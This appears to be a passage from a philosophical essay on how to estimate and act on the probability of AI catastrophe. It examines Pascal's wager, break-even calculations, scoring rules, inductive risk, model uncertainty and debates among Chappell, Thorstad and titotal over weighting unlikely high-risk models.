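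Even if Elga is right, his conclusion is about perfectly rational agents, and it doesn't require them to agree. Two people with the same evidence could put the probability of human extinction from AI at 2% and 12%, and his argument wouldn't show that either was irrational. Someone who accepts the argument should aim for a single number but still has to work out which one.

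## Can the size of the stakes show which estimate to believe?

If the evidence leaves both 2% and 12% open, one argument for using 12% is that it would be the safer number to be wrong about. Someone who uses 12% when 2% was right wastes some money and holds up some useful products, while someone who makes the opposite mistake may help to get everyone killed. Pascal argued for belief in God in much the same way, and many of the objections to his argument apply to AI too.

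### How Pascal built the wager

Pascal begins his argument about God's existence in *Pensées* by saying that "Reason can decide nothing here". He compares the question to a coin landing at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined critic replies that it would then be sensible not to bet. Pascal answers that everyone must bet, because everyone lives either as a believer or as a nonbeliever.

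He therefore turns from the evidence to the payoffs. If God exists, the believer gains everything, and if God doesn't exist, she loses nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* puts this first version in a table:

| Choice | If God exists | If God doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything gained | Nothing changes |
| Wager against God | Misery | Nothing changes |

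In the table, wagering for God is better if God exists and no worse if he doesn't, so anyone who thinks God might exist can choose without estimating a probability. But the critic points out that he may "wager too much". A religious life requires sacrifices, and if God doesn't exist, the believer has made them for nothing. Once the table includes those sacrifices, neither choice is better in both cases, and the decision depends on how likely God is to exist.

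Pascal first supposes that the chances are even. Staking one life to win three is then a good bet, because half of three is more than one. He then replaces the three lives with an infinitely happy eternity, and the odds stop mattering. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having believed in a God who doesn't, the expected value of wagering for God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

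for any p above zero, however small. Wagering against God has only a finite expected value.

Pascal's wager doesn't make God's existence more likely, and Pascal doesn't claim that it does. He offers a practical reason to believe (a benefit of having the belief) rather than an evidential one (a sign that the belief is true). When the critic objects that his nature prevents him from believing, Pascal tells him to act like a believer, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

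### The same bet on AI

Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, states the argument against building AI as a version of Pascal's wager. If an event has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, its risk outweighs any finite benefit. The destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI has a plausible chance of causing it. The risks of AI therefore outweigh its benefits.

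The argument depends heavily on the word "plausible". In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none of them declared it impossible. Leben suggests that the black hole may fall below the threshold of plausibility, while AI catastrophe is above it. That is a judgment about probability and has to come from evidence. Without that judgment, the argument would have justified stopping the collider too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar argument for banning all recombinant DNA research because there was some chance, however small, of creating a killer bacterium.

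People sometimes hear Pascal's argument where a speaker may not have intended it. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Cory Doctorow describes a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions, which reminded Doctorow of Pascal. But Doctorow also describes Bengio as very certain that the danger is coming, and someone who thinks a disaster is likely can justify preparing for it without Pascal's argument.

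Doctorow objects to the wager by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He directs the question at the people spending trillions of dollars to build superhuman AI, because no failure would prove that spending another trillion wouldn't work. The same problem affects anyone who lets the size of a payoff settle what to believe, because evidence can lower the probability of the payoff but can't reduce its size.

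### What the stakes can change

Both Leben's argument and Bengio's are about what to do. The claim that we should believe the higher estimate goes further, and an example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of value. A precaution costs 2 units and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, so that a 10% risk would become 8%. If p is the probability without the precaution, the precaution pays when

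p × 0.2 × 1,000 > 2,

which means when p is above 1%. This is the break-even probability, and in general it equals the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk removed.

| Loss from catastrophe | Cost of precaution | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | One fifth | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2 | One fifth | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | One fifth | 5% |
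| 1,000 | 2 | One thousandth | None (the formula gives 200%) |

Raising the loss tenfold lowers the break-even probability tenfold but doesn't change p. Similarly, hanging a valuable painting in a house doesn't make a fire more likely, though it gives the owner a better reason to install sprinklers.

The last row of the table shows that p(doom) isn't all that matters. In a discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that people deciding whether to donate to AI safety should focus on their chance of influencing the outcome instead of on p(doom). But the formula uses both. If a precaution removes only a thousandth of the risk, it isn't worth 2 units even when catastrophe is certain.

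High stakes can sometimes make it unnecessary to choose between estimates. LEAP's median expert gives 2% by 2050, and Hubinger gives more than 10% within a decade. Both figures are above the example's break-even probability of 1%, so both people should support the precaution if the example's costs and benefits are right. If the precaution cost 10 units, the break-even probability would be 5% and they would disagree again. The precaution is worth up to 4 units at 2% and up to 20 at 10%, so the disagreement matters for any cost in between. If the loss were ten times larger, they would agree on precautions costing less than 40 units but still disagree about those costing between 40 and 200.

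Treating the higher estimate as true can also lead to bad decisions about precautions. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, wanted the government to respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were certain. In the example, a precaution against a 1% risk is worth 2 units, but someone who treated the risk as certain would give up as many as 200 for it. She also couldn't tell a 1% danger from a 50% one when she could deal with only one of them.

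### Two models and one precaution

Now suppose that p itself is in dispute. One model of how AI will develop gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, and another gives 0.1%. If the high model is right, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 40 units and costs 2, for a net gain of 38. If the low model is right, it prevents an expected loss of 0.2, for a net loss of 1.8. Writing w for the probability that the high model is right, the precaution pays when

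38w > 1.8(1 − w),

or when w is above about 4.5%. Someone who wants to know whether the stakes justify the precaution must therefore judge whether the high model has at least a 4.5% chance of being right. The wager was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

The low 4.5% threshold is the most persuasive part of the case for caution, because a regulator can have good reason to act even if she thinks the high model's estimate is very probably wrong. At w = 4.5%, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.045 × 20% + 0.955 × 0.1%, or about 1%, which is the break-even probability. But the size of the loss doesn't determine how much weight an unlikely model deserves.

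Pascal avoided the need for such a threshold by making the payoff infinite, but that doesn't help here. If extinction is infinitely bad, a 20% chance of it has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does the 16% chance that remains after the precaution, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the precaution to doing nothing. Philosophers have made the same objection to Pascal. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer, so that option has infinite expected value too.

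In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson discuss ways to repair the argument. One is to use a kind of infinity that gets smaller when multiplied by a probability below 1, so that a 90% chance of heaven is better than a 10% chance. Another is to replace the infinite reward with a finite one large enough to make the bet worth taking for everyone in the audience who gives God any chance at all. The finite version works mathematically. In the AI example, someone who put the risk at one in a million would find the precaution worthwhile if the loss was above 10 million units. But someone has to defend that value for the loss, and a person who put the risk at one in a billion would need a loss a thousand times larger. Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities is also in dispute.

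Neither repair helps a person who thinks that AI catastrophe has no meaningful probability. As Hájek and Jackson point out in the case of God, an undefined probability multiplied by an enormous payoff is still undefined. Someone who says that nobody can estimate the risk therefore can't argue that the expected harm is huge. She could still use Pascal's first table, but only for precautions that have no drawbacks or have other benefits that make up for them. Better security at AI companies might be one, if it prevents enough ordinary theft.

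### Why forecasters should leave the stakes out

The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to raise her estimate because the stakes are high. If her credence in catastrophe is p and she reports r, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p, just as it was for rain. The cost of the catastrophe appears nowhere. If we multiplied every penalty by a thousand because the subject is so important, the best report would still be p.

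Someone could object that the two possible mistakes aren't equally serious, so the score shouldn't treat them alike. Suppose, then, that we multiply the penalty by S only when the catastrophe happens. The best report becomes

r = Sp / (Sp + 1 − p).

If S is 1,000, a forecaster with a credence of 1% should report about 91%. A government that used the reported figure as the probability of catastrophe in the break-even calculation would pay up to 182 units for a precaution worth 2, because it would count the stakes twice, once in the forecast and again in the decision.

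The forecaster also needs an honest estimate, p, before she can exaggerate by the right amount, so she can't get that estimate from a score, even one designed to favor caution. Her forecast would be more useful if she reported 1% and said separately how bad the catastrophe would be. A hospital, an army and an insurance company have different things to lose, and each could then do its own calculation.

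The stakes can still affect which proper scoring rule we choose. If we care a lot about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, we might prefer the logarithmic score, which penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score. Under either score, a forecaster's best report is still p.

### Other gods and other disasters

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that it considers too few possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way, and J. L. Mackie added the gods of the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If several gods each offer an infinite reward for worshipping them and no other, nobody can use the size of the reward to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention an even more awkward possibility, a god who punishes those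 who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

Pascal's defenders have several replies. George Schlesinger proposes that when the expected rewards are all infinite, we should bet on the most probable god. Jeff Jordan thinks we can dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals, and therefore more probable. These suggestions are reasonable, but they all rely on judging which god is more likely, and Pascal had begun by saying that reason could not decide that.

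In the AI debate, the rival gods are catastrophes that precautions might cause or fail to prevent. Leben accepts the wager against AI, then considers the possibility that humanity can't survive its other dangers without superintelligence. If so, refusing to build it could also lead to extinction. He argues that the two infinite losses cancel, which leaves ordinary benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, and that Pascal-style reasoning therefore favors building AI. (Hájek and Jackson cite him for the opposite conclusion, which is the one he sets out first and then rejects.)

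Leben's cancellation doesn't work either. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the calculation gives no answer, and we can't use it to justify deciding on the ordinary benefits alone. With finite losses, the two dangers cancel only if building AI adds as much to one as it takes away from the other, so we would have to estimate both changes. If building AI adds a 10% chance of extinction and removes a 1% chance, it is still a terrible bet.

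Other writers have made similar arguments about particular precautions. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar objects to bombing data centers that might be training dangerous AI, an idea he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. Haldar worries that the strikes could start a nuclear war and bring about the kind of disaster they were meant to prevent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on investment momentum, which a pause could end for a long time.

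We can add such dangers to the earlier example. Suppose the precaution still costs 2 units and removes a fifth of the AI risk, but has a probability q of causing some other catastrophe that is just as bad. It now pays when

1,000 × (0.2p − q) > 2,

or when p is above 5q + 1%. If q is 0.5%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 3.5%. Making both catastrophes ten times worse lowers it to 2.6%, and however bad they become, it never falls below 2.5%. LEAP's median expert, at 2%, should then reject the precaution, and Hubinger, at more than 10%, should accept it. No increase in the stakes would bring them together.

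A supporter of the precaution could reply that a war over data centers would be much less bad than extinction, which is a good reply if true. If the war counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be only 1.25%. A delay in AI-designed medicines is different. The loss is close to certain if the medicines would have worked, so it should be included in the loss from the precaution itself. If lost lives raised that loss from 2 units to 6, the break-even probability without any risk of war would be 3%. These replies depend on the details of the precaution, which could be anything from a two-week delay for testing to a worldwide ban enforced by air strikes.

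### Inductive risk

A different argument for taking the stakes into account comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

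Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. His argument supports a strict standard for anyone who declares an AI system safe. A company that is 99% sure its system won't kill everyone shouldn't announce that it is safe, although 99% would be enough for most of its marketing claims. The stakes change what the company can responsibly say and do at that level of confidence, but its credence is still 99%.

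Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A scientist often can't know how serious a mistake would be, because that depends on how people use the result. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. P(doom) fits Jeffrey's proposal well, since a donor, a regulator and a parent can apply different thresholds to the same number.

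Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so must still have decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey seems right about credences themselves, since someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting any claim about her own confidence.

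But publishing an estimate involves more decisions. A forecaster has to choose which reference classes to consider, which scenarios to leave out and when to stop looking for more. Someone afraid of understating the danger might spend far longer looking for ways AI could kill us than for ways we could survive. Even if each scenario she adds is sensible, her estimate could still be much too high. Someone worried about frightening investors could make the opposite mistake.

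Rudner's argument is a good reason to search longer when the stakes are high, and to look equally hard for mistakes in both directions. Gowers gives a similar reason for joining the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He didn't know how worried to be, and with so much at stake he wanted more people to think seriously about the question. In the two-model example, someone who gives the high model a 3% chance wouldn't buy the precaution yet. But finding out for certain which model was right would be worth up to 1.14 units to her, because there is a 3% chance that it would lead her to a net gain of 38.

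### Practical reasons for belief

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that the benefits of a belief can be a good reason to have it. William James gave the example of a climber who can escape from a mountain only by making a dangerous leap. Believing he can do it makes him more likely to succeed. It would be odd to criticize him for his confidence, even if his evidence beforehand was poor.

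The climber's belief helps make itself true. Belief in a high p(doom) would tend to make catastrophe less likely, because people who took the danger seriously would probably do more to prevent it. That may be a good reason to want people to worry, but a forecaster who expects them to worry should lower her estimate.

Practical reasons can also favor the low estimate. Gowers writes that he used to avoid studying the risk from AI, partly because he was afraid of the responsibilities he might discover. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without working hard to reduce that risk. For someone in his position, a low estimate had benefits, such as a quieter conscience and more time for mathematics. If benefits can justify a belief, these count too, even though they have nothing to do with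 whether AI is dangerous.

As a defender of practical reasons could point out, the survival of humanity matters more than a mathematician's peace of mind. But protecting humanity depends on how we act, and we can act well without changing our beliefs. Hájek and Jackson distinguish between believing in God and making a religious commitment by acting as if God exists. Similarly, an engineer can design a bridge for a once-in-a-century flood without believing that one is coming. A government could use 12% as a planning assumption in the same way, as long as it said so. If it presented 12% as its best estimate, people would mistake a safety margin for evidence.

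The argument is harder to dismiss if more than one credence is rational given the evidence. Philosophers called permissivists think two people can rationally hold different credences on the same evidence, and Jackson has used this view to defend Pascal. If 2% and 12% are both rational responses to the evidence, someone who chooses 12% because of the stakes hasn't gone against her evidence.

This would allow her to hold the higher estimate, but it wouldn't show that a person who stayed at 2% had made a mistake. It would also make her count the size of the loss twice, first when she moves to 12% because the loss is so large, and again when she multiplies 12% by that loss. At 2% the precaution in the example is worth up to 4 units, and at 12% it is worth up to 24. She may think that so much caution is right when the evidence is this unclear, but then she is defending a rule for making decisions,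 which she could follow openly without changing her credence.

### Epistemic risk

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Richard Pettigrew offers a different account of how attitudes to risk can affect belief, where the risk is of being inaccurate. Before people have evidence, they need a prior, a starting credence that they will later update. A cautious person might choose a prior that can't turn out to be very wrong, while a bolder person might risk being badly wrong for the chance of being almost exactly right. Pettigrew argues that both attitudes can be rational, and that they permit different priors.

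A simple case with two possibilities, doom and no doom, shows how this works. Suppose a person gives a weight λ to how accurate she will be in the best case and 1 − λ to how accurate she will be in the worst. If her prior r in doom is at least 50%, the best case for her accuracy is that doom happens. Using the Brier score, she wants to minimize

λ(1 − r)² + (1 − λ)r².

This has the same form as the forecaster's expected penalty, with λ in place of p. If λ is above 50%, her best choice is r = λ. If λ is 50% or less, she should choose 50%, the prior that limits how wrong she can be.

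A bold person with λ = 90% could thus start with a credence of 90% in doom. But the calculation is symmetrical, so starting at 10% would be just as good, and her attitude to epistemic risk doesn't determine which she should choose. A cautious person would start at 50% here, so caution doesn't favor the high estimate either. The 50% figure also depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the same weakness that the principle of indifference has.

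Pettigrew's view could help explain why informed people still disagree. Suppose two people start with credences in doom of 90% and 10%, then both learn something that is nine times as likely if doom won't happen as if it will. The first person's credence falls to 50% and the second's to about 1.2%. More such evidence would bring them closer, but there may not be much more before people have to decide how to build AI. On Pettigrew's account, both could be rational. They differ because they started with different credences, and neither chose a starting credence based on the number of lives at stake.

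## Is a small chance that the high estimate is right enough to act on?

Someone who can't decide whether the probability of doom is 2% or 12% can weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right, as in the earlier example with two models. If she gives the higher one a 10% chance, her own p(doom) is 3%. This is the best version of the Pascal-style argument, because she considers the stakes only after setting the probability, when she decides whether a risk that is probably small but could be large is worth a precaution.

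Her doubt about which account of AI is right is model uncertainty, which differs from doubt about what will happen if a particular account is right. A gambler who knows that a die is fair is unsure only how it will land, while one who suspects that it is loaded is also unsure of the odds.

### When the argument could be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The people who wrote it could have made a mistake, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe, the full probability is

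P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and X has a probability of 1% if it is. The first product is still about one in a billion, but the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. (Ord and colleagues give X a probability of only one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, and get a total of just over one in a million.)

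A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the share of flawed papers is probably higher.

Physicists sometimes give probabilities so small that the chance of a flaw in their argument matters more. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the argument for that figure had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, that possibility would add more than 10⁻⁴⁰ to the total probability of disaster, as long as the chance of disaster given a flaw was above 10⁻³¹.

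An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and haven't destroyed the Earth. But observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The risk can be tiny even when the argument for safety is flawed, so we can't work out how likely a catastrophe is in such cases from how often experts make mistakes.

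One objection to this method is that it seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument is perfectly reliable. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies differently for AI, arguing that the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is true, but critics of p(doom) doubt those probabilities.

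A second argument can also reduce the risk. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. This works only if the arguments can fail separately. Two arguments that AI is safe because progress will be slow would both fail if progress turned out to be fast.

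Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be wrong. But someone who was 90% sure that we should accept the report's figure as it stands would still estimate the probability at about one in a million in the first example.

### What the formula does to p(doom)

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are far above one in a billion, so the formula has less effect on them. The size of the effect depends on the chance that an argument about AI is flawed, which Ord and colleagues suggest breaking down into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about twice as large as their highest prediction. NASA lost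 a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Suppose an argument about AI has a 90% chance of using an adequate theory, an 80% chance of using an adequate model if the theory is adequate, and a 99% chance of correct arithmetic. The probability that it is sound is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 71%. Suppose also that the probability of doom is 2% if the argument is flawed.

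| Probability of doom if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.58% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 99.99% | 72% |

Accounting for model uncertainty makes the 0.01% estimate 58 times larger, so someone who relies on a single argument for such a low figure should worry much more than that figure warrants. But it also greatly lowers an estimate of 99.99%, like Yampolskiy's. It moves extreme estimates toward whatever we would believe without the argument, so it doesn't always favor caution.

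It also gives LEAP's median expert little reason to move toward Hubinger. If her 2% came from one argument, she would need at least an 8.2% chance that the argument was flawed to reach 10%, and 8.2% would be enough only if doom were certain whenever the argument was flawed. The formula is also meant for the result of an argument, not for a considered credence. She has probably allowed for some mistakes in her 2% already, so applying the formula to it would probably count the same doubt twice.

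The bigger difficulty is the 2% in the last step. Most people would agree that a collider is unlikely to cause destruction even if a particular safety argument fails, but they disagree about the probability of AI doom without such an argument. Replacing the 2% with 30% would raise the 0.01% estimate to 8.6% instead of 0.58%.

### Chappell and Thorstad on small weights

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell turns this method into a general rule. He argues that a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high is enough to make them high in expectation, even if a model that deserves 99% credence implies that they are low. He is writing mainly about the value of the long-term future, in defense of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major priority now.

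To illustrate his point with a simplified example, suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one. Now suppose the risk is 20% in this century but vanishes afterwards, and humanity then lasts a million centuries. Removing this century's risk would now gain 200,000 centuries in expectation.

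The second picture is a version of what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. David Thorstad argued in 2022 that the hypothesis is probably false, which would weaken the case for making extinction risk an overwhelming priority. Chappell replies that this isn't enough, because even if the hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true in the example, removing the risk still gains about 2,000 centuries in expectation. He later said Thorstad had committed the "best model fallacy", choosing the most likely model and calculating as if it were certain.

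Thorstad responded on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that it gives a doubtful hypothesis a useful probability without offering new evidence for it. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: existential risk is very high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

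He compares it to a deliberately silly "time of carols" hypothesis, in which someone ties up all future people and plays them Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can invent any number of such futures, and since they can't all happen, most must have tiny probabilities. In the example, the time of perils adds as much to the expected gain as the constant-risk model only if its probability is about one in 200,000, and it adds almost nothing if its probability is one in a billion.

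Thorstad also warns against repeatedly giving doubtful claims a small chance of being true. If an argument depends on twelve such claims, and each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the argument has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. A future of 10³⁰ people would then shrink to an expected one million. He makes this complaint about the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) defends the importance of extinction risk by pointing to a possible future of 10⁵² people.

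In the comments, Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. His original post allowed people to give a hypothesis a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely thought it deserved one. He also objected to Thorstad's demand that defenders of the hypothesis supply extensive evidence, because people disagree about which claims are implausible, and neither side can assume that its own starting point is the default. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought the carols were a poor comparison because many people in future centuries will want to keep humanity safe and will work to do so, while nobody has a lasting reason to impose endless carols.

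Mathers is right about the carols, but that doesn't show that the time of perils hypothesis deserves a probability of 1%. Chappell is right that Thorstad needs the hypothesis to be extremely improbable, not merely unlikely. Thorstad is right that someone has to defend the probability assigned to it. They disagree less about how to calculate than the exchange suggests, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about how probable the hypothesis is.

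One reader of Chappell's post, tobycrisford, raised a further problem with accusing people of overconfidence. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an enormous future must also think that if humanity reached some distant century, extinction in that century would be extremely unlikely. That could look as overconfident as giving the enormous future a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the expected length of the future would still be infinite if the risk fell gradually, to 1/N in the Nth century. But the first million centuries would add only about 14 centuries to that expected length. For the expected future to be enormous within any realistic time limit, the risk would have to fall faster, or later centuries would have to be worth much more than early ones.

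Chappell's warning against relying on the best model applies to p(doom) too. A person who thinks AI will probably remain an ordinary technology can't conclude from this that her p(doom) is negligible. That probability also depends on how likely she is to be wrong and how dangerous AI would be in that case.

The huge multiplication in Chappell's argument doesn't carry over to p(doom). Giving a model 1% weight can multiply the expected value of the future thousands of times, because there is no obvious limit on how large the future could be. But it can add at most one percentage point to p(doom), because a probability can't exceed 100%. That is a large increase for someone whose estimate is 0.01% but a small one for someone at 10%.

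Thorstad's point about specific claims applies only partly here. Any detailed story of an AI takeover deserves a low probability, but doom includes every such story and many that nobody has thought of. There are also many ways to survive, so we can't work out the probability of doom by counting stories.

In an earlier post, *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell applied model uncertainty to the probability of existential catastrophe. He leaned toward about 1% and considered estimates below 0.1% or above 5% more extreme. He admitted that these were "basically made-up numbers", and the same is true of the weights in most such averages.

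### Harriet and the humble cosmologist

The blogger titotal examines what happens to made-up weights in *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (2024), an unfinished draft. In the first of two examples, Harriet is undecided between three models of AI. In one, AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. In the second, progress is slower, and early accidents lead people to impose limits that usually work. In the third, current AI is mostly hype.

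| Model | Harriet's credence in the model | Probability of doom in the model | Contribution to her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable AI | 5% | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Cautious optimism | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Complete skepticism | 25% | One in a trillion | Almost nothing |

Her p(doom) is 5.7%, although she is 95% sure that the true model gives doom a probability of 1% or less. Almost nine tenths of the total comes from the model she finds least likely. If she moved half of that model's weight to the skeptical one, her p(doom) would fall to 3.2%. Raising the skeptic's estimate from one in a trillion to one in a million would make no noticeable difference.

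In the second example, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He says he doesn't know, but under pressure he says that it is above 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and that he has no idea of its order of magnitude. He therefore gives a 1% chance that it lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it lies between 10% and 100%. A few days later he reads in the newspaper that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

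The journalist's arithmetic is correct. Let x be the unknown probability of shutdown. If belief is spread evenly over the powers of ten, the density at x is proportional to 1/x, since each band is ten times as wide as the one below it and must hold the same 1%. The total has to be 1, and the integral of 1/x from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 is 100 ln 10, so the density is 1/(100x ln 10). To get the average, we multiply x by its density and integrate:

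∫ x × 1/(100x ln 10) dx = (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰)/(100 ln 10) ≈ 1/(100 ln 10).

Since ln 10 is about 2.303, the average is about 1/230, or 0.43%. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, because half of the bands lie below it. About nine tenths of the average comes from the top band, where the cosmologist gave a 1% chance that the danger is between 10% and 100%.

### Was the average wrong?

The draft argues that something has gone wrong, using two cases in which acting on the average seems mad. In the first, the cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to use an inventor's device that would protect us from shutdown forever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the average, he should use it, since 1 in 1,000 is less than 1 in 230. In the second, a man named Charlie is 99% sure that AI risk is nonsense but gives a 1% chance that a new AI data center would kill everyone. He has to decide whether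 to bomb it and risk a nuclear war. Going by the average, it seems he should bomb it if the chance that the war would cause extinction is low enough.

Charlie can refuse without rejecting the average. The attack would kill people for certain, a nuclear war could be terrible without causing extinction, and someone else might build the same system a year later. All of these count in his calculation, and the last could mean that the attack removes very little of the risk.

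The cosmologist's case is harder to explain away, but it may only show that he doesn't believe his own numbers. Suppose a reliable test shows that a patient has a 1% chance of carrying a gene, and that carriers have between a 10% and a 100% chance of dying from it, distributed like the cosmologist's top band. Her risk of dying from the gene is about 0.39%. If survival is all she cares about, a pill that removes this risk but kills 1 patient in 1,000 would be worth taking. Her median risk of zero would be a bad reason to refuse it. This is the same calculation as the cosmologist's, but it seems sensible here because the 1% came from evidence.

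In the comments on titotal's draft, a reader called harfe raises a related objection, that the median depends on how a person divides up her beliefs. Someone with a 3% credence in doom could describe this as one model in which doom has a 3% chance, or as a 97% chance of living in a world that will survive and a 3% chance of living in one that won't. Her beliefs are the same either way, and the average is 3% under both descriptions, but the median is 3% under the first and zero under the second.

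Will Howard, another commenter, blames the cosmologist's prior, and the arithmetic supports him. The cosmologist chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as his lower limit because it seemed absurdly small. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the average would have been 4.3%, and with 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ it would have been 0.043%. Vasco Grilo notes that the average approaches zero as the limit does. Howard adds that the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical prior for ignorance about a yes-or-no event, would give 50%. We learn very little about simulations from an answer that can be anything from zero to 50% depending on how someone expresses ignorance.

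Howard thinks the cosmologist should have started near zero, because most things that could be true aren't, and then asked how far the argument for simulations should move him. This approach also answers part of titotal's complaint that averaging favors dangers nobody can disprove. The cosmologist's figure makes shutdown thousands of times more likely than a dinosaur-killing asteroid this century, which titotal puts at around one in a million. Someone who starts near zero doesn't have to give every undisproved danger a 1% chance of being serious. Howard admits that the difficult part is turning a clever argument into a probability when there are no observations to count.

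The other diagnosis is that a single number misrepresents ignorance. Grossi's distinction between risk and uncertainty supports the cosmologist's first answer, that he didn't know. If he had stopped there, or given only a range, the journalist would have had nothing to average. But he gave exact weights, which committed him to 1 in 230.

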